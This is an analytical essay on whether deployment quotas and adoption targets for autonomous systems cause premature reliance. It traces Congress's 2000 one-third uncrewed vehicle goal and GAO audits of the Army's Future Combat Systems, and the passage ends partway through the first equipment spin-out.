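# Deployment quotas, adoption targets and premature reliance on immature autonomous systems

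## What counts as autonomy, maturity and a deployment target

Governments, armed forces and large employers sometimes set targets for the use of autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. A deployment target is the number of machines or programs that should be in service by a certain date, and it is a quota if it binds the people responsible for meeting it. An adoption target is the share of people, firms, offices or services that should be using a technology by a certain date.

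The case for such targets comes largely from impatience with slow delivery, and that impatience has grounds. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the largest programs of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The opposing worry is premature reliance, which means that people come to depend on a system for a task, with no adequate fallback, before anyone has shown that it does the task reliably. It is hard to establish whether targets cause this, partly because "autonomous", "mature" and "deployed" each have several meanings.

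### Uncrewed and autonomous

An uncrewed vehicle ("unmanned" in older laws and reports) has nobody aboard. An autonomous system carries out a task for some time without a person directing each action. A system is often both, but it can be one without the other.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, is uncrewed but has little autonomy. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a pilot and a sensor operator fly it by remote control, usually from the continental United States over a satellite link, while a second ground station near the front handles take-off and landing. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a last defence against incoming missiles on crewed Navy ships, but the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as able to search for, detect, track and engage targets and assess kills autonomously.

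An air force could meet a target for uncrewed aircraft entirely with Reapers, without handing any decisions to software. Any problems it then had would not be evidence about reliance on autonomy.

The Pentagon has narrower definitions for weapons, in a policy called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. It is operator-supervised if an operator can watch and halt the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes many guided missiles.

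The same machine can therefore move between categories when its owner changes the rules for using it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself under a supervising operator, but in practice the operator reportedly makes the final decision on each strike. The article adds that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Anyone counting "autonomous systems" against a target has to account for this, because the count can rise without any machine doing more on its own.

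### What a readiness level measures

The usual yardstick for maturity is the technology readiness level, or TRL, a scale from 1 to 9 that the American space agency NASA pioneered and the Pentagon later adopted. GAO lists the levels in roughly these terms:

| TRL | What somebody has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in paper studies |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative and on paper |
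| 3 | Separate elements behaving as predicted in analysis and laboratory studies |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory, in a rough version |
| 5 | Components working together with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype working in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system working in an operational environment |
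| 8 | The finished technology working in its final form under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeding under mission conditions |

Most arguments about maturity concern the step from level 6 to level 7. At level 6, the "relevant environment" may be a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulation of operations. Level 7 requires the prototype to be tested in the real setting, in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space. When GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) audited the Army's Future Combat Systems program, Pentagon policy accepted a demonstration in a relevant environment before product development began, but preferred one in an operational environment. The auditors insisted on level 7 because leading commercial firms and successful Pentagon programs had met that standard. A program office and its auditor can therefore agree on the facts about a technology but disagree about whether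 it is mature.

A technology can reach TRL 7 and still be unreliable. Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses, and a readiness level does not include that probability. For example, a delivery robot that gets stuck on one trip in ten has a 90 percent chance of completing any single demonstration run. If it completes that run on a real street as a near-final prototype, its navigation technology could reasonably be rated TRL 7, even though the robot would still get stuck on about one trip in ten in later use.

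GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* states that an assessment does not judge whether a project can reach its performance goals. The readiness scale ranks technologies by the kind of setting in which they were demonstrated. Testing against reliability expectations comes during product development, after the technology has reached level 6 or 7, and work to achieve sufficient reliability continues into production. Assessors also rate "critical technologies", the new or newly applied elements that a system needs to meet its requirements. A vehicle can therefore have good ratings for all its critical technologies even if its parts have never worked together for a month.

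Software ratings can also go out of date, because a rating describes the version demonstrated and software changes. For weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

### Auditors and testers

Two American bodies supply much of the evidence on whether weapons were ready. One of them, GAO, is outside the Pentagon and relies on program documents, questionnaires and interviews. The Pentagon may accept GAO's recommendations and still be slow to carry them out. GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the costliest weapon programs.

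The other body is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or the operational test office for short. Congress established it in 1983, and its head is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on operational testing, according to the National Academies. In operational testing, unlike a developer's own trials, typical users operate the equipment in the field, "under realistic combat conditions" in the words of the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section. The same section lets the President remove the director but requires an explanation to both houses of Congress, which gives modest protection to an official whose job includes reporting poor test results.

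The Pentagon has a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, which programs are supposed to complete within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route. The lack of a critical report from the office is little reassurance about the others.

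### Five kinds of target

Targets differ in what they count, and so in the ways an organisation can satisfy them.

- A share of a fleet by a date, such as the goal Congress set in 2000 for one-third of certain combat fleets to be unmanned. Because it is a fraction, retiring crewed vehicles moves it as surely as buying uncrewed ones.
- A number of units by a date. Here the size of the existing fleet drops out, and a cheap, simple machine counts for as much as an expensive one.
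- A rule preferring uncrewed systems. It may have no number and no deadline. It shifts the burden of argument, so that an official who wants a crewed vehicle has to explain why.
- A population adoption rate, for example the percentage of a country's firms that use AI. The government that announces it usually does not control the people who must do the adopting, and a survey typically decides what "use" means. One trial in the past year may be enough.
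- A staff usage measure, such as the share of employees who open an AI tool each week. An employer can see this figure directly and can attach rewards to it. Employees, for their part, can raise it without doing any real work with the tool.

Fleet shares and unit counts put pressure on whoever has to build the systems. The two measures of use mostly concern products that already exist, so if they lead to premature reliance, rushed development plays little or no part in it. A preference rule without a date creates no time pressure unless a deadline comes from somewhere else.

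### From target to reliance

The suspicion consists of five claims: someone in authority sets a target, developers tie their work to its date, officials count success in units or users, managers or testers skip or weaken the evidence of reliability, and people then depend on the system. All five must be true in the same case, and each needs its own evidence.

The easiest link to check is whether a target exists. A target needs a text that states a number or a preference, and someone who answers for the result. A minister's hopeful speech or an industry forecast doesn't qualify. If missing the date has no consequences for anyone's budget or career, there is little reason to expect the remaining links to follow.

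A program's plans should show whether the target date drove development. The signs would be a schedule worked backward from the target, a start with technologies below the required TRL, or a final date that stays fixed while earlier steps slip. If a manager moves the date because the technology isn't ready, the date is no longer driving development. These signs are also common in programs that have nothing to do with autonomy quotas. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some of the largest weapon programs were postponing interim milestones without changing their delivery dates. The programs it assessed include satellites, missiles and radars. An immature start is therefore weak evidence that a target drove development. A document or witness connecting the two would be much stronger evidence, as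 would a comparison with similar programs that had no target.

Officials' progress reports show what they count toward a target. If the reports give the number of systems delivered but omit how many work on a given day, the link between targets and premature reliance holds. A legislature or ministry could break that link by writing a target that counts a unit only after it passes an operational test, which would reward testing.

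Most of the present argument in Washington is about the link concerning evidence. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would mitigate the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. He was worried about a revision still to come, so his letter cannot confirm that anyone cut a test. A waived test, a trial with stand-in equipment, or units fielded before the test report would confirm it. Some of this is recorded. The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior-level review of an autonomous weapon for "urgent military need", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

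A weapon can also receive too little testing for reasons unrelated to a deployment target. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that large workforce reductions in 2025 left the operational test office's remaining staff with more work than they could handle. If a weapon was fielded that year without enough testing, understaffing might be the reason.

An automated weapon can be tested before it is produced and deployed, as Phalanx was. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* records that the gun exceeded its reliability specifications in operational tests aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977. Production began in 1978, and the first ship to carry it in service received it in 1980.

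A military service depends on an autonomous system once it has retired the older equipment, let the manual skill lapse, or written a war plan that fails if the system does. An office depends on an AI tool once it has cut the staff who used to check the work. A service does not depend on machines that sit in a warehouse, or on machines whose work a crewed unit stands ready to take over. Nor does an employee depend on an AI tool if they open it every Monday to meet a usage target and then do the job by hand.

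War, commercial competition or enthusiasm can lead people to depend on an unproven system even when nobody has set a target number or date, so evidence of premature reliance alone would not show that a deployment target caused it.

### Missed, wasted or relied on

Critics of deployment targets often conflate three bad results. Suppose an army aims to have 1,000 supply robots in service by a given year. If only 600 arrive, it has missed the target. If all 1,000 arrive but stay in storage because soldiers find them useless, it has met the target and wasted the money. If all 1,000 arrive and the army disbands its truck companies before learning how the robots perform in mud, it has relied on them prematurely.

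Only the case of the disbanded truck companies supports the suspicion about targets, and it is also the least visible in audits. GAO (2020) names inadequately developed technology as a source of significant delays, cost overruns and performance gaps. Delays and overruns mean missed targets and wasted money, but a performance gap becomes premature reliance only when someone is depending on that performance. GAO also reports that middle-tier programs are ending without delivering anything fit to field. That is a poor return on the money, but soldiers cannot depend on a weapon they never receive. A program may also miss its date because a tester objected and someone heeded the objection.

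Reliance can also be premature without causing an accident, because it depends on what people knew when they gave up the fallback. An army that gave up its fallback before knowing whether its robots could handle the mud relied on them prematurely, even if they later handled it well. Such cases are hard to study because, unlike missed dates and overspent budgets, they usually leave no record.

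## How a legislature sets a share and a date

In October 2000 the US Congress set the armed forces a goal that one-third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, should be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal is in section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001. Congress passes such an act every year to set military policy and authorise spending, but separate appropriations laws provide the money. The goal's chief sponsor was John Warner, a Virginia Republican and former Secretary of the Navy who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

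### Warner's argument

Warner explained his reasons in an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare*. He first noted that almost half a million Americans died in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea and more than 50,000 in Vietnam, but none died in combat in Kosovo. He concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the scale of those earlier wars, and that the forces should therefore move toward uncrewed vehicles for their most dangerous missions.

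He also hoped to attract recruits, because he thought young people would enlist to learn high-technology skills and some would stay for a full career. But he said in the same interview that the military's hardest personnel problem was keeping people with those skills, because private firms paid them more. More robots could make that shortage worse. Two years later, the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), which the Army had requested, found that uncrewed systems of the time needed many more repair and maintenance technicians than crewed ones.

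Warner's other reason was that the services resist new technology. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense in the 1970s, had told him that the Air Force opposed stealth aircraft only because the technology belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Warner planned to go through DARPA again, with $200 million to $300 million in the fiscal 2001 budget. He doubted that the services could convert existing planes and armoured vehicles, so he expected designers to start from scratch. They would have about ten years to design, build and field a new combat aircraft, less than the Pentagon's largest programs now take on average.

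None of this is an argument that the technology would be ready. Warner conceded that the deadlines "are a challenge" and said that somebody like him sometimes had to "take out their shotgun and fire it into the heavens" to get attention. He seems to have chosen the dates to provoke a reaction.

The people who would have to buy or build the machines were encouraging. Paul Hoeper, the Army's chief weapons buyer, said that developing uncrewed ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. He expected trouble afterwards, when soldiers would use the new vehicles just like the old ones until a bright officer worked out better tactics. Philip Condit, the head of Boeing, thought that companies could develop and test uncrewed bombers and tanks without much difficulty, but he worried about the cost of producing them in quantity while the Pentagon was also paying for three new crewed fighters. He added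 that it would take careful testing to learn whether uncrewed vehicles could gather information and tell targets apart as well as people do.

Both men had reasons to be optimistic. The Army wanted lighter vehicles that it could ship quickly to distant wars, and a vehicle without a crew can be lighter because it doesn't need armour to protect one. Boeing was already developing an uncrewed combat aircraft. Their caveats about tactics, money and judgement in the field have proved more accurate than their forecasts about development.

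### The money

Nextgov's *Senate beefs up high-tech readiness* (2000) reported in May that Warner's committee had first added $246.3 million for uncrewed air and ground systems and directed the Pentagon to develop them "aggressively". The bill then before the U.S. Congress reserved $200 million of research money for DARPA's joint programs with the military services.

The House and Senate agreed on a smaller addition of $146 million, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000), to speed up work toward uncrewed combat aircraft by 2010 and uncrewed ground combat vehicles by 2015. The amount reserved for DARPA fell to $100 million. The same act authorised $38.9 billion for military research, development and testing, so the addition was less than 0.5 percent of that budget.

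The Senate approved the act by 90 votes to 3, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 649*. The vote covered the whole law, which also included a military pay rise and health care for retired service members, so it does not show that 90 senators thought the dates were realistic.

### What section 220 requires

Section 220 of U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000) sets a deployment target, not a quota. The enacted text begins "It shall be a goal of the Armed Forces". It requires the Secretary of Defense to report (the Secretary "shall submit" a report), but it does not oblige anyone to reach one-third.

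Later writers described the target as stricter and broader than it was. The National Research Council wrote that Congress had "mandated" that at least one in three future Army combat systems be unmanned. *Senators Love Robots*, a 2006 article on Military.com, presented it as a call for one-third of all military vehicles, in the air and on the ground, to be robotic by 2015. In 2020 the news outlet FedScoop described a plan for 30 percent of all Army vehicles to be driverless.

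Section 220 defines the aircraft fleet narrowly, as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force then planned to have in 2010, plus at least 30 uncrewed combat aircraft able to penetrate working enemy air defences. With 60 crewed aircraft, 30 uncrewed ones would be exactly one-third of the fleet, and every two additional crewed aircraft would require one more uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force could do little to raise the uncrewed share by retiring crewed planes, because the law ties the crewed part of the fleet to a plan that already existed.

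For ground vehicles, the law counts only those that the Army acquired through Future Combat Systems, its program for a new family of networked vehicles. Tanks and troop carriers already in service did not count. If the Army bought no combat vehicles through that program, the one-third requirement would not apply to any ground vehicles.

Section 220 also covers semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems, not only autonomous ones, provided that the services can deploy them, give them new tasks, recover them and use them again. This excludes cruise missiles, which are not recovered, but includes a vehicle that a soldier steers by radio the whole time. The Army could therefore have reached one-third with remotely controlled vehicles alone.

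The law required a single report, due on January 31, 2001, three months after the President signed the act. The Secretary of Defense had to cover:

- a schedule and budget for each joint program with DARPA to demonstrate uncrewed combat aircraft or ground vehicles;
- each service's acquisition strategy, with all costs through 2030;
- for the Army, how it would move from its existing plan for Future Combat Systems to one capable of meeting the ground vehicle goal;
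- for the Navy, a plan for an uncrewed combat aircraft that could fly from carriers;
- for the Air Force, when it would evaluate its demonstration aircraft, and how soon it could then begin full development and procurement.

Section 220 did not require any later report on progress, so nobody had a duty under it to tell Congress in, for example, 2005 how large the uncrewed share was or whether the dates still made sense.

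Congress set no penalty for missing either date. It neither threatened to withhold money nor named an official who would answer for the result. It also set no reliability condition. Section 220 requires the aircraft to be able to penetrate air defences, but it does not specify how often they must succeed or who must test them. It sets no performance requirement for the ground vehicles, so even vehicles that broke down every day would have counted toward the target.

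In the same act, Congress did set a condition of this sort for a crewed aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the fighter could not enter full development until its demonstration aircraft had flown adequate tests and the Pentagon had certified that it met set criteria. The committee said it wanted to prevent "premature entry" into that phase. For the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, Congress used section 220 to request the "earliest possible transition" into the same phase. The Air Force would evaluate the demonstrations first, but Congress did not set a standard for them to meet.

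### A preference in place of a date

In 2006, four years before the first deadline, Warner's committee tried another approach. It proposed a Pentagon-wide policy of preferring uncrewed systems in new programs. Under the proposal, which *Senators Love Robots* quotes, officials would have to certify that an uncrewed system was "incapable of meeting program requirements" before developing a crewed one.

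The committee's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. If the Army wanted a new ambulance, someone who proposed a driverless one would ordinarily have to show that it would work. Under the proposal, someone who wanted a driver would have to show that the driverless version would not work. That can be hard to show for a machine nobody has built yet, since its supporters can always say the next version will be better.

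In the fiscal 2007 authorization act, Congress enacted a preference for uncrewed systems in new Pentagon programs and directed the Pentagon to explain any case in which it chose otherwise, according to Inside Defense's *DOD Asks Congress To Rethink Law's Preference For Unmanned Systems* (2011). In 2011 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove the preference, arguing that it "potentially imposes cost and schedule burdens".

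The preference has no date, so it does not push anyone to field a machine early. But as with the one-third goal, a program manager can satisfy it by choosing an uncrewed design, even if the design turns out to be unreliable.

### What engineers thought in 2002

The National Research Council's committee examined the ground vehicle technologies after Congress had set the date. Its members came from universities, national laboratories and defence companies. They described the technologies for autonomous operation as "still embryonic", and noted that it had taken more than 40 years to develop even rudimentary uncrewed aircraft, which encounter far fewer obstacles than ground vehicles.

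The committee thought the biggest problem was perception, a vehicle's ability to recognise what is in front of it. In 2002, uncrewed vehicles could not reliably detect obstacles, especially "negative" ones such as ditches and holes. They had essentially no ability to drive themselves on unstructured roads. Developers had not evaluated off-road driving in unknown terrain, at night or in bad weather. The committee found no evidence that a vehicle could drive cross-country by itself at a useful speed under combat conditions.

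It also found no agreed measures of how well perception systems performed and no procedures for comparing one algorithm with another. So even if Congress had put a reliability condition into section 220, the Army could not have checked whether systems met it until someone developed the tests.

The Army had not said what it wanted its uncrewed vehicles to do, so the committee made up four examples. It then estimated when the technologies for each would reach technology readiness level (TRL) 6, at which a prototype works in a relevant environment.

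| Example | What it would do | How people would control it | TRL 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Explore buildings and tunnels | An operator drives it remotely | 2005 |
| Donkey | Carry supplies for a small unit | It follows or goes ahead of soldiers, with some autonomy | 2009 |
| Wingman | Scout or fight alongside crewed vehicles | It carries out an assigned mission by itself | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack enemies as a team of robots | The team acts by itself and exchanges information over a network | 2025 |

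The committee called these dates optimistic. The dates depended on developers filling every gap in time, including those the committee had rated difficult and risky. The Wingman, the first of the four that resembles an uncrewed tank, would reach TRL 6 in the same year that one-third of the fleet was supposed to be in service, and full development, production and testing of the finished vehicle would come after that. For simpler "entry-level" vehicles, the committee allowed two years after the technologies matured just to put the parts together and test them.

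The committee expected the technology to rate at a much lower readiness level in realistic combat conditions than it had in earlier demonstrations. Developers had shown their vehicles in good weather, on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interfering. The committee warned that uncrewed vehicles would be a liability on the battlefield unless developers perfected the vehicles' perception.

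Some vehicles had a chance of arriving in time. The committee assumed that basic remotely driven vehicles already existed, and section 220 would have let the Army count them if it acquired them as combat vehicles through Future Combat Systems. By 2002 the services were using a few remote-control machines for mine clearing, cave searches and bomb disposal. An Army task force thought that a supply carrier of the Donkey's type could join Future Combat Systems as an upgrade by 2009, though it is debatable whether such a carrier is a "ground combat vehicle". But the National Research Council thought it unlikely that all the technologies for a follower vehicle would reach TRL 6 between 2003 and 2006, when the program's first version needed them.

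Remote control would have made the goal easier to reach but less useful. The committee thought it impractical to expect soldiers to steer uncrewed vehicles continuously, and the coordinator of the Pentagon's joint robotics program said that all users ultimately wanted autonomy. A robot that a soldier has to drive from a distance keeps that soldier safer but does not free them for other work. It also becomes useless whenever a hill or an enemy jammer cuts the radio link.

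The Army, meanwhile, had no coherent plan for building uncrewed vehicles for Future Combat Systems, although its strategy for meeting the one-third goal was due in Congress in January 2001. The National Research Council blamed the lack of defined requirements. A goal that specifies only a share leaves out requirements such as how fast a vehicle must go or what it must carry.

### What was in service by 2010 and 2015

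The Air Force was flying armed Reapers by 2010, but the Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft poorly suited to well-defended airspace. No uncrewed strike aircraft of the kind section 220 describes was in service.

The ground vehicle goal failed too. In 2009, six years before the deadline, the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the only program whose vehicles counted toward the goal. Some work on its uncrewed ground vehicles continued, but the budget line in the U.S. Army's *FCS Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2013) shows $34.8 million in fiscal 2012 and nothing from 2013 on.

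In April 2015, Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said that the Army would fall well short of one-third, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said that it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. The Army had used ground robots successfully for certain jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs, but this did not amount to automating a third of its combat vehicles.

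During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army had pursued the more ambitious goal of developing driverless trucks because insurgents were attacking its supply convoys. Versprille reports in *Army Still Determining Best Use for Driverless Vehicles* that the trucks never reached the battlefield. Bryan McVeigh, a project manager, told her that his team would have to show that the technology was mature before Army leaders would let the team commit resources. Money was also short by then. According to Shyu, the Army's budget for research, development and acquisition had been falling twice as fast as its overall budget since 2011.

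By McVeigh's account, as the 2015 date approached, the Army was holding back a technology until someone could demonstrate that it worked, which is the reverse of premature reliance. Soldiers judged the robots they already had in the same way. In the U.S. Army's *Dyess*, an official of that name says that soldiers don't want to give back a system that works, while one that doesn't ends up in a storage container. The Army was also getting rid of systems that it judged ineffective.

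The remaining difficulties were technical as well as financial. In 2020, five years after the deadline, FedScoop reported that AI had made it much easier to process large amounts of data, but that uncrewed vehicles still faced too many unfamiliar situations in city fighting. It also quoted a release in which Shawn McKay, the lead author of a RAND study, said that human operators still had to watch the road and take over when the automation could not handle a situation.

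### Two readings of the goal

Warner's defenders can say that he never needed the fleets to reach one-third. *Senators Love Robots* observes that nobody expected them to do so literally. On this reading, the goal was a way to get money and attention for a field the services were neglecting, and missing the dates did not matter much.

The National Research Council's findings give this view some support. Its committee thought that uncrewed ground vehicles lacked a powerful advocate and that too few Army users were asking for them. It recommended a dedicated program manager and a more concentrated development effort rather than a slowdown. The committee wrote that, since Congress had acted, uncrewed ground vehicles "will definitely be part of the future Army", and that the open question was when the technology would be ready.

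But it is hard to tell how much the goal added. The Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft program and the Army's agreement with DARPA on Future Combat Systems both predate the act, and Section 220 refers to them. The push for driverless trucks came from attacks on convoys. The goal's clearest contribution is the extra money, but Congress could have authorised $146 million for research without setting a share or a date.

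The criticism that Congress picked dates without support from any technical assessment is mostly right. Warner offered no such assessment, and Hoeper's assurance about 2015 was a remark in an interview. The National Research Council's estimates came two years later, and even on optimistic assumptions they put the first autonomous fighting vehicle at the prototype stage in 2015. The dates were defensible only for remotely driven or follower vehicles, and the law's supporters did not present the goal as a modest plan for such vehicles.

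The second reading seems to me stronger as an account of the dates, and the first as an account of why Warner wanted them.

Neither shows that the goal caused premature reliance. The armed forces never had the uncrewed fleets, so they could not have depended on them. The dates could still have distorted development work. Future Combat Systems is the most likely place to find such distortion, because section 220 required the Army to explain how it would change that program to meet the goal.

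## How a fixed schedule outran the technology in Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the Army's plan to rebuild its fighting brigades around a radio and computer network. The network would connect 18 new systems. Eight were types of crewed vehicle, including successors to the Army's tanks, infantry carriers and howitzers, and the rest were drones, ground robots, unattended sensors and missiles. Paul Francis, who directed GAO's work on weapons buying, told a House subcommittee that the first stage would cost $92 billion and equip 15 brigades, about a third of the active Army, by 2020 (Francis 2004, *The Army's Future Combat Systems' Features, Risks, and Alternatives*). Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from audits he oversaw.

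The Army's heavy units had enough firepower but took too long to reach a distant war, while its light units got there quickly but lacked firepower. The new vehicles were supposed to be light enough to fly on a C-130, a medium-sized transport plane, and still be as deadly and as hard to destroy as the existing heavy force. Because thick armour would have made them too heavy, the plan relied on drones and sensors to find the enemy and a network to pass on the location, so that the crews could fire first.

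This made the crews dependent on the network by design. An FCS crew would have had much less armour than a tank crew to protect it if it got bad information, so an unreliable radio link or drone could have led to deaths in a vehicle some distance away.

### Starting early on purpose

The Army scheduled five and a half years, from May 2003 to November 2008, between the start of development and a decision on production. It planned to have the first brigade ready for use in December 2010. According to Francis, the Pentagon usually needed more than five and a half years to develop one major system. The Army was developing a network and 14 systems at once, and had no money yet for the program's other four systems.

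To meet those dates, the Army had to overlap stages that normally follow one another. Engineers would still be developing technologies while others designed vehicles around those technologies and factories prepared to build the vehicles. The first demonstration of all the parts working together would come in early 2010, after production deliveries had started. The Army planned to go ahead even if some parts weren't ready in time for the production decision.

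Army officials told GAO that 2010 was an ambitious date and that the program wasn't really ready for development when the Pentagon approved it. The Army pressed on because its leaders wanted "irreversible momentum", which they thought they needed to change the service's culture. That wish is understandable in a large bureaucracy, but such momentum also makes it harder to stop when a test goes badly.

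FCS accepted technologies below TRL 6, the Pentagon's minimum for starting development, if the Army expected them to reach that level by a design review in July 2006. The senior official who approved the program seems to have had doubts, because he ordered another full review for November 2004. GAO's *Improved Business Case Is Needed for Future Combat System's Successful Outcome* (2006) reports that this review had not taken place by March 2006 and probably never would.

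### What GAO counted

GAO went back to the program every year. After Francis's testimony came GAO's *Future Combat Systems Challenges and Prospects for Success* (2005), the 2006 report, GAO's *Key Decisions to Be Made on Future Combat System* (2007) and GAO's *2009 Is a Critical Juncture for the Army's Future Combat System* (2008). These are the main figures:

| Year of report | Critical technologies at TRL 6 or above | At TRL 7 or above | Lines of software | Army's cost estimate | Production decision due |
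|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8 of 32 | 1 | 34 million | $92 billion | 2008 |
| 2005 | – | 1 of more than 50 | 34 million | $108 billion | 2012 |
| 2006 | 18 of 49 | 0 | – | $160.7 billion | 2012 |
| 2007 | 35 of 46 | 1 | 63.8 million | $163.7 billion | 2013 |
| 2008 | 32 of 44 | 2 | 95 million | $160.9 billion | 2013 |

The technology counts are not strictly comparable because the Army split some technologies, dropped others and re-rated a few. Unlike the other cost estimates, the 2005 estimate leaves out future inflation.

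In 2004, Francis counted 53 critical technologies and described about three-quarters of them as below TRL 7. The Army's own ratings from April 2003, which GAO published later, were lower. They grouped the technologies more broadly and put 24 of 32, also three-quarters, at TRL 5 or lower, which was below even the Pentagon's minimum. The Army had also found that the network would need ten times as much radio bandwidth as was available.

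The Army restructured the program in July 2004, adding four years to the schedule and restoring the four systems it had been unable to fund. In March 2005, GAO said that if everything went to plan, the Army would know by 2008 what it should have known about the program in 2003. But progress on the network, software and requirements was slower than the Army had expected.

By 2006 the Army had turned 552 statements of what soldiers needed into about 11,500 requirements for how the whole collection of systems should work, and it expected to derive roughly 90,000 more for the individual systems. Many of these would have to change once engineers learned what was feasible. In 2003 the Army had forecast that 87 percent of its critical technologies would be at TRL 6 by 2005, but an independent review in April 2005 found that only 18 of 49 had reached that level. The forecast dates for lightweight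 armour and compact stored power had both slipped by five years.

The program's own count of mature technologies then almost doubled in a year, to 35 of 46, but nobody independent checked it. One of the technologies it upgraded was the ducted fan, a propeller inside a ring, used on the smallest FCS drone. Officials had rated the fan TRL 4, but GAO reports that a single demonstration in demanding conditions convinced Army leaders it had reached TRL 6. When soldiers later tested a drone with this kind of fan, it broke down after an hour and a half on average.

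According to the 2007 report, the Army had wanted the vehicles to weigh less than 20 tons, but a design with enough protection weighed 27 to 29 tons, making it practically impossible to fly on a C-130. Independent estimates put the program's cost between $203 billion and $234 billion. The Army's estimate remained lower, partly because it planned to cut the program from 18 systems to 14.

In 2008 the number of mature technologies fell to 32. The Army had lowered the ratings of seven technologies since the start, and eight were no more mature than they had been in 2003. The software estimate had reached 95 million lines, although the Army said the latest rise came from including the operating system for the first time. Some programmers told GAO that they received requirements late or poorly defined, and that the compressed schedule left no time to analyse them properly.

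The Army moved the production decision from 2008 to 2013, so the schedule was not literally fixed. But every revised schedule still overlapped development with production. The Army always left about two years between its main design review, which should confirm that the design works, and the decision to start building. In 2008 it still planned to hold most tests of the complete brigade after production began. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, warned in 2007 that each phase of development would begin before engineers had the test results from the previous phase.

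By the 2013 production decision, Congress would already have appropriated about $39 billion for FCS, and the Army would have requested another $8 billion. GAO called this "an untenable situation for decision makers".

The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in June 2009 after spending six years and an estimated $18 billion on it, according to DefenceTalk's *Army Ground Force Modernization Plans*.

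### The robots

GAO wrote much less about the robots than about armour and radios, perhaps partly because of which technologies the Army listed as critical. The Army's April 2005 list, which GAO printed in full, has 54 entries, but none is for autonomous navigation, the ability to drive across country without a human driver. The closest entries are software for joint work between crewed and uncrewed vehicles and software for recognising targets, both at TRL 5. Yet in 2002 the National Research Council had called perception the biggest technical problem for uncrewed ground vehicles. The Army could have brought all 54 technologies to TRL 6 without demonstrating autonomous navigation.

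The Army was developing an autonomous navigation system and kept funding it for a while after the cancellation. In 2005, the program's engineers listed weapons that reload themselves and the safe operation of uncrewed ground vehicles among the requirements that might prove technically infeasible. By 2007, people in the program worried that brigades might be unable to use the robots as planned, and that commanders would severely restrict armed robots if soldiers didn't trust the robots' aim.

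The network's problems also affected the robots. GAO describes them as completely dependent on the network for exchanging commands with their operators, so a slow connection would spoil remote aiming. To help crewed vehicles survive, the Army counted on robots and drones, but it expected to lose many of these machines to enemy fire. It would then have to buy more or leave the crews exposed.

When the Army cut the program in 2007, it dropped two of the four classes of drone and kept all eight types of crewed vehicle. The Army gave the smallest drone the cancelled drones' job of carrying a laser to mark targets. This required a more powerful engine, but the drone still had to fit in a soldier's backpack. Other systems would have to take over mine detection.

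MULE, a larger ground robot, had versions for carrying supplies and clearing mines, and a related design was armed. The Army planned to put an anti-tank missile on the armed robot but had not secured money to adapt the missile. It dropped the supply version from fiscal 2010. After the cancellation, MULE was still a candidate for a later batch of equipment, but no fighting unit ever received one.

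### Production before good test results

Since 2004, the Army had planned to "spin out" finished pieces of FCS to existing units. In 2008, GAO warned that the Army intended to make the production decision for the first batch before testing ended, based on tests that used substitute radios because the real ones were not ready. Army officials conceded that tests with substitutes would not necessarily measure performance well.

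The first batch of equipment continued after FCS ended. The Pentagon told the Army to make it a separate program for infantry brigades, with a production decision in December 2009. The batch consisted of the small drone, a small ground robot, two kinds of unattended sensor, a missile launcher, and a kit of radios and computers that connected the sensors to headquarters.

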